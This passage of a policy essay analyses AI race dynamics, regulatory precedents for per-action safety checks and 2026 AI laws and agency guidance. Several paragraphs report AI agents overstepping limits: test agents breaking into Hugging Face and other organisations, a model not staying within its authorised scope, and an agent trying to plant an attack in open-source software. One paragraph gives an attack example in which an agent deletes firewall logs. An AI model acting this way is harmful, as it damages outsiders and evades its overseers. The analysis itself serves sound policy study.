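*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies this model to one way of reducing enmity, in which a company promises to share any extremely large profits it later earns. Such a promise would also provide some of the sharing that ARIA assumes.

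When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9 and a lead of 0.45, the safety level is only 0.5. A developer could use a large lead to wait for proofs, but a typical lead at the frontier is shorter than most of the certification times considered earlier.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how fast companies would develop AI when speed both improves their chance of a commercial prize and increases a risk that all of them share. Safety knowledge accumulates as time passes, so a slower company reaches each level of capability better prepared. A company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard, which adds up the rate of catastrophe over time, by at least

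Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of arriving early and π the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. The formula multiplies r by N because each company counts only its own share of the danger. The rest of the formula is the incentive to overtake the others.

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. Each company will then delay by a month only if that reduces the hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. If a common rule delayed all three together, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough, because no company would fall behind the others. In the resulting scenario, racing companies go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, this takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe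 is 6 per cent.

Extra competitors increase the danger, as in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. If each new company adds its own hazard instead of sharing a fixed total, companies may slow down, but the overall risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

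Trust also becomes harder with more players. Suppose ARIA's payoffs stay the same but one defector is enough to spoil the outcome. A player with four rivals who decide independently would have to be about 87 per cent sure of each one to be 57 per cent sure of all four.

Gan's most relevant result for a gate concerns safety rules that don't limit speed. If every company has to devote 25 per cent of its computing to safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. One reason it doesn't fall further is that companies respond to safer development by raising the share they use to make AI more capable from 50 to 75 per cent. If they devoted the same share to safety but kept to a common pace, the risk would be 4 per cent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, provides for audits but sets no speed limit, so Gan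 doesn't expect it to slow the race.

A compulsory gate that checked only single actions might have the same weakness. It could reduce the danger from each action, but it wouldn't slow the training of new models, so the race could continue.

Gan's 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three racing companies would spend half their computing on research. If the period of rapid progress is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces that behaviour. Gan's percentages are therefore not forecasts, and the comparison between one company's restraint and a common rule is more useful. When one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. Similarly, ARIA's lone gated player usually loses the race to an ungated one.

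### Races in which players can respond

A real developer could see a rival drop its gate and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate k, expressed as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate u with its own capability and shrinks at rate v with its rival's.

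The outcome depends on the effective hazard h, which is the constant disaster rate that would make an all-out race exactly as costly as the real, possibly rising, risk does:

- If h is below (1 − k)(u − v), firms can't sustain a safe pace, because racing is more profitable even when both do it.
- If h is between that level and (1 − k)u, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − k)u, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping to a safe pace is.

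Suppose k is 0.5, u is 2 and v is 1, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. In an example with h at 0.9, each firm gets 0.40 if both keep to the safe pace and 0.345 if both race. But a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races would get only 0.340 by slowing down until the rival caught up. It does better to keep racing, even though both firms would be better off if neither raced.

The middle case resembles ARIA's stag hunt, but firms can respond to each other's moves, so they can cooperate under weaker conditions. Each firm can keep to a safe pace for as long as the other does, and race forever after any violation. Under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions, this threat sustains restraint whenever both firms prefer joint restraint to a joint race. If the same reasoning applied to ARIA's game, the required value of *a* would fall from 0.505 to 0.278 at 50 per cent risk, and from 0.91 to 0.50 at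 10 per cent risk. A ten-year wait would meet both lower thresholds even with no interim value.

The threat works only if the rival notices the violation in time to respond. In ARIA's model, the defector wins 95 per cent of the time, which leaves the rival almost no chance to do so. Fudenberg and Koh examine this problem by letting firms hide new models for a fixed time. With a constant disaster rate of 0.9 and the other values above, their formulas imply that a firm able to hide indefinitely would get 0.417 by racing in secret, compared with 0.40 for keeping to the agreement. Restraint can therefore survive only a short delay in detection.

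This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information about rivals' capabilities usually increases the danger. But the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so a leader that learns its rival is close behind can only protect its position by taking more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can use the same information to detect and punish violations. Developers who exchanged certificates would probably reveal something about their progress, and whether this made them safer would depend on how quickly they could react.

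To react, a developer must also be able to rejoin the race. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that can't restart once they stop. A gated developer that had dismissed its ungated research team and sold its spare chips would be in a similar position, since its threat to resume racing wouldn't be credible.

People may respond to a race less calmly than the players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a behavioural experiment in which risky actions sped up a player's progress but added to that player's own risk. Falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. The risk fell only on the player who took it, while an accident in ARIA's game ruins everyone. Still, a gated developer with an ungated rival should expect to fall behind, so it would face this pressure from the start.

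In ARIA's model, players can't pretend to have a gate, but a real developer could publish certificates for some systems while secretly running others. In the stag hunt, a player who trusts its rival has no reason to cheat, since secret defection is worth 0.51 and honesty 0.66. It needs inspections to reassure it that the rival is honest too. In the prisoner's dilemma at 10 per cent risk, secret defection is worth 0.89, so inspectors would face players with a strong motive to deceive them. Certificates alone wouldn't expose the deception, because they cover only the systems a developer chooses to submit.

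## How a competitive handicap becomes a demand for a rule on everyone

The regulator added to ARIA's game was already willing to punish ungated AI. Real governments usually act because someone asks them to, and a firm that loses business through its own caution has an obvious reason to ask. A handicap can lead to a mandate in five steps:

1. A product harms people who neither make it nor buy it, so its price leaves out part of the damage.
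2. A firm that adds a safeguard pays for it and loses customers to firms that don't.
3. The careful firm, the victims or the wider public ask for a rule that binds everyone.
4. An incident makes the danger hard for politicians to ignore.
5. Evidence that the safeguard works at a bearable cost helps the regulator defend the rule against its opponents.

Real cases can skip a step or take them in a different order.

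### Why a firm might ask for regulation

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a firm can profit from a change that raises its own costs, provided the change hurts its competitors more. Suppose a careful manufacturer already spends £5 a unit on a gate and its rival spends nothing. A mandate costs the careful firm another £1 a unit in paperwork and costs the rival £6. If the market price then rises by £3, the careful firm earns £2 more on each unit and the rival earns £3 less. Unless the higher price loses it too many sales, the careful firm gains from the mandate whether or not the gate makes anyone safer.

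Such a firm rarely campaigns alone. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, used the example of laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because they profited when the legal shops were shut. A campaign for compulsory gates could similarly unite people who fear AI with companies that sell gatekeepers.

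A company that would profit from a ban on a dangerous practice may still be right about the danger, so an alliance of this kind doesn't prove that a rule is bad. But the company's support is weaker evidence than support from a company that would lose money.

### Unfiltered access to American stock exchanges

The closest precedent for a gate on each action comes from share trading. Only members can send orders straight to an American stock exchange, so brokers let hedge funds and other customers trade under the broker's identifier. Under "unfiltered" or "naked" access, a customer's orders reached the exchange before the broker had checked them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5. The rule requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that exceed a credit limit, look like mistakes or break trading rules, but it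 doesn't require them to prove that the controls will always work.

Lee's *Land of Sponsored Access* gives figures for the size of the handicap from Aite Group, the consultancy where he worked. An unfiltered order took 250 to 350 microseconds, while a filtered one sent from a computer beside the exchange took 550 to 750, roughly twice as long. The checks averaged about 125 microseconds, so they explain less than half of the gap. Filtered access also tended to cost more, and the filters could wrongly reject many orders from traders who place and cancel orders in bulk.

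These were heavy penalties in a market where acting first is profitable. Crossing Wall Street's *“Naked Access” now 38% of U.S. Trading* (2009) quotes a Reuters report that unfiltered access had grown from 9 per cent of American share trading in 2005 to 38 per cent. In its final rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC noted that some brokers had refused to offer unfiltered access because of the risk, but thought that without a ban "competitive and economic pressures" could force them to offer it. The SEC gave this pressure, the second step of the mechanism, as a reason for the rule.

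The careful brokers had commercial motives too. According to Lee, most of the largest investment banks opposed unfiltered access, as did two smaller firms, FTEN and Lime Brokerage. They argued that it endangered the whole market and let rivals undercut them. Its defenders replied that customers ran their own checks, and that the arrangement helped small firms compete with big brokers who traded enough to earn volume discounts. SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule* records meetings with Lime, FTEN, several banks and a group of high-frequency trading firms, so the SEC heard from both sides.

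Lime's campaign combined the two interests that Yandle described. Lime had never allowed unfiltered trading. In March 2010, two months after the SEC proposed the ban, Lime Brokerage (2010) advertised a new product designed to comply with it. On the day the SEC adopted the rule, Lime announced in a press release that its checks added less than 10 microseconds of delay, and predicted that firms which ran a customer's software and the broker's checks on one machine would have difficulty complying.

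Several trading errors helped lead to the rule. In September 2008, mistaken orders from a single firm briefly cut Google's share price by as much as 93 per cent. A year later, Southwest Securities reported a $6.3 million quarterly loss because a broker that traded through it had far exceeded its credit limits. The SEC also calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares priced at $20, would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if it ran for two minutes before anyone noticed.

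The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the best-known incident. Mehta and Westbrook reported in *SEC Seeks Ban on Unsupervised Access to Stock Market* that the commissioners approved the proposal by five votes to none, after pressure from Senator Ted Kaufman among others. On 6 May, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and then recovered. The SEC cited this crash when it adopted the rule, and the crash may have weakened the opposition.

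The cost was modest for an industry of this size. The SEC estimated that 1,375 brokers would together spend $114.4 million initially and $112.9 million a year after that, or about $83,000 each at first and $82,000 a year. A broker that had to build its controls from nothing would spend about $300,000 at the start. Some firms objected that the true figure was between $500,000 and more than $2 million a year. The SEC answered that its estimates were averages and that most brokers already had most of the controls. Those brokers would have to change very little, so they had little reason to oppose the rule.

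The SEC conceded that the rule could limit algorithmic trading by some small firms and lead small brokers to merge. One objector said the delay would put some of those trading firms out of business. The SEC still gave small brokers no exemption, because it had designed the rule to reduce significant financial and regulatory risks. It did excuse brokers that only forwarded orders from one exchange to another to get a better price, because another broker would already have checked them. These brokers still had to block orders that looked like mistakes.

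Brokers were supposed to comply by 14 July 2011, but three industry groups said that many firms had no automatic credit limits and that bond traders had hardly used such checks. The SEC (2011) gave them until 30 November for those parts of the rule. The rule went from proposal to full compliance in less than two years.

A common rule also solved a problem for the exchanges. Nasdaq had written a weaker rule of its own, but an exchange that demands checks risks losing orders to one that doesn't. The SEC's rule covered every exchange, so traders could no longer avoid the checks by moving. Traders could still compete on speed, so a broker could attract them by offering faster checks. Lime's claim of 10 microseconds comes from an advertisement, but if it is roughly right, a gate that added 125 microseconds on average could add less than a tenth of that delay once someone had a reason to improve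 it.

### Automatic braking on American railways

Positive train control automatically stops a train before it hits another train, takes a curve too fast or runs through a switch set the wrong way. Competition did almost nothing to get it installed. The National Transportation Safety Board had recommended it for decades, but a railway that installed it alone would have had to equip thousands of miles of track without being able to charge its freight customers more. Railways also run trains on each other's lines, so one company's equipment is of limited use unless it works with everyone else's.

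On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress responded within weeks by passing the Rail Safety Improvement Act. It required positive train control by the end of 2015 on lines with regular passenger services, and on main lines where the largest freight railways carry chemicals that are poisonous to inhale. Other lines were generally exempt.

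Congress required the system without waiting for evidence that it was worth its price. In its 2010 rule, the Federal Railroad Administration later estimated that over twenty years the system would cost between $9.5 billion and $13.2 billion, depending on the discount rate, about twenty times the estimated safety benefits of $440 million to $674 million.

The railways couldn't stop the law, so they fought to delay it. As the 2015 deadline approached, they warned that they would halt passenger trains and some chemical shipments rather than operate illegally. Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed extensions to 2020, when the railways finished the work. A disaster can produce a mandate even if no careful firm lobbies for it, but this mandate took twelve years to come fully into effect. At the frontier of AI, where the lead typically lasts about seven weeks, most technical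 requirements would be obsolete after a delay that long.

### The table saw that stops when it touches skin

SawStop, an American company, makes a table saw that detects the electrical difference between wood and skin. If a finger touches the blade, a brake stops the blade quickly enough to turn a likely amputation into a small cut. ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule* recounts that SawStop's founder, Steve Gass, and his associates asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 2003 to set a standard for all table saws.

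The CPSC took eight years to open a formal rulemaking, which drew about 1,600 comments (CPSC, 2023). It took another six years to publish a proposal, and the vote to do so was only three to two. *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (CPSC, 2017) would have required a saw to cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe moving towards the blade at one metre per second. The agency published a revised proposal in 2023, but withdrew it on 29 September 2025 and announced that it didn't intend to issue a final rule (CPSC, 2025). Any new attempt would have to start with a new proposal.

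The handicap was large. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CPSC Seeks Comments on Its Proposed Safety Standard Addressing Blade Contact Injuries* (2023) cites the CPSC's estimate that a manufacturer would spend $100,000 to $700,000 redesigning and retooling each model. Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* warns that the cost of a saw would more than double, sales would fall and small firms might close. The Institute is the manufacturers' trade body and was defending its members, so its forecast needs some caution, but the design was clearly expensive enough to keep most manufacturers from adopting it voluntarily.

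SawStop also owned the patents, which passed to the German company Tooltechnic Systems when it bought SawStop in 2017, according to a CPSC document. A mandate might therefore have raised rivals' costs and earned royalties from them for the firm that had asked for it. Lime sold a fast version of a check that other brokers could write for themselves, whereas SawStop's competitors might have needed its permission to comply with the rule.

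The campaign did have disinterested supporters. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* reports the National Consumers League's figures of 54,850 blade injuries a year, including 4,000 amputations, at a cost to society of more than $4 billion. The CPSC estimated that its rule would prevent or reduce over 49,000 injuries a year. The Power Tool Institute argued that voluntary standards were making saws safer, but ENR cites a CPSC analysis that found no fall in injuries from 2010 to 2018, even though manufacturers had adopted a voluntary standard for better blade guards.

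Other parts of the government sided with the manufacturers. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, called the CPSC's analysis of the effect on small firms deficient, and the Federal Trade Commission recommended rolling the proposal back. When the CPSC announced the withdrawal, its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, objected to rules that "diminish consumer choice" or give foreign competitors an unfair advantage. Both complaints fit the table-saw proposal, the second because SawStop had a foreign owner.

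His point about choice had some force, because most of the harm falls on the person using the saw. Many users could have bought a SawStop and decided not to, whereas passengers on the Chatsworth commuter train had no say in its brakes. CPSC staff estimated that 30,800 people went to emergency departments in 2015 after contact with a blade, but these injuries happened one at a time, and no single accident forced Congress to act. Good evidence that the saw's brake worked didn't outweigh the expensive redesign, a patent owner who stood to profit and the lack of a public disaster.

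### The argument over AI in 2026

AI developers have now been through the early steps. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, and it reported a fourth incident in September. The victims weren't party to the tests, so the harm was external.

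Caution has also put the companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised in September. A developer that withholds a model gives its rivals time to overtake it. We don't know how many customers OpenAI lost, so the evidence for this second step is weaker than it was for the brokers, whose market share the SEC could track.

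Requests for common rules soon followed. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating how fast the industry advances, and global cooperation between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, posted "Dario is right". Employees published a letter with almost the same title, *Pacing the Frontier*. They have less to gain than their employers from a rule that holds rivals back, although any who own shares could still benefit.

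Salop and Scheffman's theory gives a reason to be wary of the companies' support, because a leading developer can spread the cost of audits and reports over billions of dollars of revenue, which a start-up can't do. OpenAI and Anthropic also differ from Lime, which had refused to offer the practice it wanted banned, because they were asking for rules after their own systems had broken into other people's. But Anthropic committed itself to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI promised to match it. A company interested only in burdening its rivals would have waited for a law. However, the commitment costs much less than a pause, so it is weak evidence of how much either company would sacrifice.

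Neither company sells formally gated AI. Their support is evidence that developers want common rules, but has almost no bearing on whether they would accept a requirement for proofs. Amodei's proposals could all become law without anyone having to write a safety specification. They are also meant to slow the race, which a gate on individual actions would not do, so a company could consistently support a common pace and oppose a gate.

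Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can restrain itself at least once without a law, but it doesn't address Gan's point that one company's restraint removes only part of the danger.

Donald Trump's opposition matters more, because he can block a federal mandate. He said in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and at the end of the month he promised never to "stifle" the technology. On the same day he and six technology companies signed the White House accord, which nobody can enforce in court. By early October there had been harm to outsiders and a series of incidents in the United States, and companies were asking for rules, but the president was unwilling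 to impose a gate.

It also lacked the fifth step. By 2010 many brokers had used pre-trade checks for years, and Lime could say how many microseconds they added. No developer can yet point to a formal gate that controls a frontier model in production and say how much it slows the model, so a legislator who wanted to require one would have no working example to copy. The companies best placed to supply an example may be those that sell simpler permission checks for AI agents, such as FIOR. They would profit from a law that made such checks compulsory and would have the same reason as Lime to ask for it, but they would have no reason to ask for proofs that their products can't provide.

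### Whether a moderate handicap creates the most pressure

Pressure for a mandate may be strongest when the handicap is moderate, though this is an inference from the three cases and not an established result. If a safeguard barely handicaps firms, they adopt it without a law. If the handicap is severe, few firms adopt the safeguard, so few want to force it on others, and the rest have good reason to resist.

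In the earlier example of a ten-second action, delay and false rejections cost the operator about 7.6 per cent of the action's value. The gate prevents harm worth 10 per cent of that value, but an operator that bears only a tenth of the harm saves just 1 per cent. Without a rule, the operator would install the gate only if it cost less than 1 per cent, while a mandate would do more harm than good if the gate cost more than 10 per cent. At 7.6 per cent, the gate falls in the range where society gains from a rule and no operator will act without one. This range widens as more of the harm falls on outsiders.

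Politics doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, as the cases show.

| Safeguard | Handicap for a firm acting alone | Pressure the hypothesis predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on share orders | Moderate for most brokers, possibly fatal for a few traders | Strong | Rule adopted within ten months of the proposal |
| Positive train control | Very large | Weak | Law passed within weeks of a crash, then a five-year delay |
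| Finger-sensing saws | Large | Weak | Proposal withdrawn 22 years after the petition |

The trading rule fits best. The careful brokers were numerous and powerful, their handicap was big enough to lose them business, and most of the industry could comply cheaply. The table saw also fits, but its failure has other explanations. A cheaper brake with the same patents might also have failed, and an equally expensive one might have succeeded if it had protected bystanders.

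Positive train control is an exception to this pattern. Congress required it even though it cost far more than the harm it was expected to prevent. If enough people die at once, Congress will evidently impose a rule without competitors asking for it. The railways still used the cost to win five more years to comply.

None of the three tests the claim that safeguards with little competitive handicap spread without a law. Amazon's verified encryption code, discussed earlier, supports the claim because the company adopted it voluntarily and it ran faster than the old code. But one company's decision is weak evidence. Knowing the outcome also makes it easy to call a handicap moderate. A proper test would measure the handicaps of many safeguards before anyone had campaigned for a rule, then see which became compulsory.

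If the hypothesis is right, the first mandates for AI will probably require checks on what agents may do with other people's money, data or electricity. In these cases the operator escapes most of the harm, and a competitor without the check has a real but limited advantage. Proofs of frontier models will probably not be required first, because certification could take so long that the lead changes hands several times before a developer finishes. Fixed rules that add only about 2 per cent to an agent's running time may need no mandate in companies that bear their own losses. A disaster on the scale of Chatsworth could bring a much more demanding rule, and if nobody had built a working gate by then, legislators would have to guess at the deadline.

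## What current rules require before an AI system acts

The main AI laws in place by late 2026 don't require a gate, and legislators had no working one to copy. American state laws mostly require the developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious accidents. Cybersecurity agencies recommend checking every action an AI agent takes, but companies don't have to follow the advice. Aviation authorities accept formal proof as evidence that software is safe, but they don't require it.

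A government can impose six kinds of duty on the people who build or run an AI system. From weakest to strongest, they are roughly:

1. **Disclosure:** publish information about the system or file it with an authority.
2. **Internal controls:** adopt a safety procedure and follow it.
3. **Outside audit:** let an independent assessor examine whether the procedure works or whether staff follow it.
4. **Approval before deployment:** wait for a decision from someone who can refuse.
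5. **A check on each action:** let a person or a program block an action before it takes effect.
6. **Formal proof:** show mathematically that the system or its action meets a safety specification.

The order is only approximate. A check on each action may be weaker than a good audit if it only confirms the agent's identity. A government could also require a formal proof but let the developer check it, so nobody outside the company would have to approve anything.

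### Disclosure and internal controls

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the third American state, after California and New York, to adopt a law based on the same template. New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three states require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit. The RAISE Act therefore combines disclosure with internal controls.

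In Illinois, for example, SB 315 (the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

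From January 2028, a large developer must publish a plan for managing these risks and comply with it. The plan must explain which capabilities the developer considers dangerous and how it weighs its safety assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The developer must also publish a summary of those assessments by the day it deploys a new model. Officials may therefore have no chance to read the summary before release, and the developer doesn't need their consent to deploy.

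The developer chooses its own danger thresholds, but the law then requires it to follow them. If a company's plan promised to deploy a model only behind a formal gatekeeper, Illinois law would make that promise binding. However, the company could change the plan and wait up to 30 days to publish the change and its reason. A rival that relied on the promise might therefore learn of its withdrawal a month late, more than half the seven weeks that a typical lead at the frontier lasts.

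The penalties are also small. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In ARIA's game, with a 50 per cent accident risk, a $3 million penalty for dropping the gate would make gated AI the best choice in every case only if winning the race were worth no more than about $15 million.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An event generally qualifies only if someone dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. The July break-in at Hugging Face apparently met neither condition. It might still have qualified under another category, which covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that reveals a greater risk of catastrophe. That category excludes deception in a test designed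 to provoke it, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued either that the break-in qualified or that it didn't.

The most strongly worded rule in the Illinois law is a filing requirement. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's identity, offices and owners, not the model's safety. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a May version of the bill, set the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a full year of penalties would be less than 0.1 per cent of revenue.

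### Outside audits

Under Illinois SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 and let the auditor see material it has withheld from the public. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move "from transparency to verification", but the auditor verifies by examining documents and procedures, not by proving theorems.

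The auditor mainly checks whether the developer substantially complied with the law, including its own safety plan. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass by following it. Audits are also so infrequent that, at the usual rate, the lead at the frontier will change about seven times between audits. An auditor who finds a serious fault has to describe it and may recommend improvements, but cannot take the model off the market.

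California made its new audits voluntary. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which will assess the risks of AI systems. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California.

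SB 813 could nevertheless help gated AI in two ways. An organisation that applies for state recognition must propose its own metrics and methods, so one that specialised in formal proof could ask the state to accept proof-based ones. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard will count as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer whose gatekeeper had passed such an audit might find it easier to defend itself, which would add to the savings on liability and insurance discussed earlier.

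The voluntary White House accord, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, addresses similar issues. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. A signatory that broke its promise would risk only harm to its reputation and the president's displeasure.

### Approval before deployment

The European Union's AI Act has the most demanding entry requirements of these laws. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring or credit scoring and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Legislators have postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

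Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which means checking the system against the EU AI Act's requirements for risk management, data, record-keeping, accuracy, security and human oversight. Article 43 lets the provider do this assessment itself for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. An outside body that can refuse a certificate is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

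The list includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so a controller that protected a European grid's frequency would probably be high-risk. The manufacturer could still assess the controller itself, declare that it complied and sell it without outside approval. The Act imposes strict internal controls on such systems, with much larger penalties than in Illinois. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

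Article 9 contains the closest counterpart to a safety specification. Before selling a system, a provider must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set in advance. For the grid, the threshold could be the one-in-100,000 limit used earlier. But the provider may show that the system meets the limit by testing a sample of situations, the kind of evidence Dalrymple wanted to replace. A proof could strengthen the provider's technical file, but the Act doesn't require one.

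A substantial modification requires a new assessment, so a provider that replaces the AI model might have to repeat the assessment. A gate on each action would reduce the technical work, but the provider would still have to show that the new system met the Act's other requirements.

The human oversight rules in Article 14 apply while the system runs. Its supervisors must be able to understand its limits, override its decisions and stop it. They don't usually have to approve each decision, so a controller that acts every five minutes could keep running until someone intervenes.

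Remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, is an exception. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt some police, migration and border uses. This check is compulsory before an action, but it is done by people, who look for a mistaken identity instead of predicting the consequences. At the £2 per review assumed earlier, two reviewers cost £4 per match. That may be affordable for occasional identifications, but not for an AI agent that takes thousands of actions an hour.

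China has required some advance scrutiny of chatbots since August 2023. Companies must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. These rules mainly cover the content a service produces, whereas a gatekeeper would examine the effects of an agent's actions.

### Advice to check each action

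The clearest official support for a gate on every action comes from cybersecurity agencies. On 1 May 2026, agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It recommends a central policy decision point for every agent action, but the agencies mean a check on who is acting and what they may do.

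A policy decision point is a program, separate from the agent, that decides whether the organisation's rules allow each request. The agencies want this check on every request because permissions can become out of date. In one of their examples, a customer-support agent gets broad access when it starts up and keeps relying on that first approval. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, uses the old approval to reach customer accounts, and then moves on to the agents that handle bills and refunds. Checking each request could have stopped the attack at the first account.

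Permission can also be too weak a test. Suppose a company lets an agent install software updates and gives it wide access to files. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the records that security staff would need to detect an attack. The agent had permission to delete files, so a check on the agent alone would have let it proceed. To prevent this, the check would also have to consider who made the request, or treat deleting logs as dangerous in itself.

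The agencies therefore recommend that a person approve any high-impact action before it happens, and that the system's designers or operators decide which actions those are. For example, a request to delete logs should wait until someone has reviewed it. The agencies also suggest fixed limits that an agent can't override, and explicit control flows that restrict its plans. The system built by He and colleagues, which checks a flowchart before the agent acts on it, would be a strict way to do this. But the guidance would also accept much looser methods, including a second agent that compares new tasks with the organisation's policy, similar to the judging model in *AgentBouncer*.

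When an agent is uncertain, the agencies want it to stop and ask a person. This is sensible for an agent that handles refunds, but not for a grid controller, which can't safely stop. The guidance recommends backup arrangements and ways to keep a failing system partly working, but not the guarantee that ARIA wants from a backup controller.

More broadly, the agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks until security practices and standards mature. For the grid, this is more restrictive than a gate. An operator that followed the advice wouldn't let an agent based on a language model balance the grid, even with a policy decision point. The guidance is mainly about such agents, so it applies less directly to a specialised controller trained for the grid.

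None of these measures is legally required. The agencies call them "recommended best practices", and the document carries a disclaimer that it isn't legal advice. Such advice can have legal effect if a government buyer copies it into a contract, a regulator adopts it or a court treats it as the standard of a careful company. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) lists American government procurement requirements among related, quickly developing rules, and advises organisations to keep records of how they reduce risk.

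The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the agencies behind the joint guidance, published further advice on 20 August in response to evidence that agents were already affecting outsiders. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that a government-backed safety assessment in July found 19 instances, across 10 test runs, of agents taking autonomous actions involving real people or organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to plant an attack in an open-source software project. The attempt failed, and the researchers found no evidence of harm.

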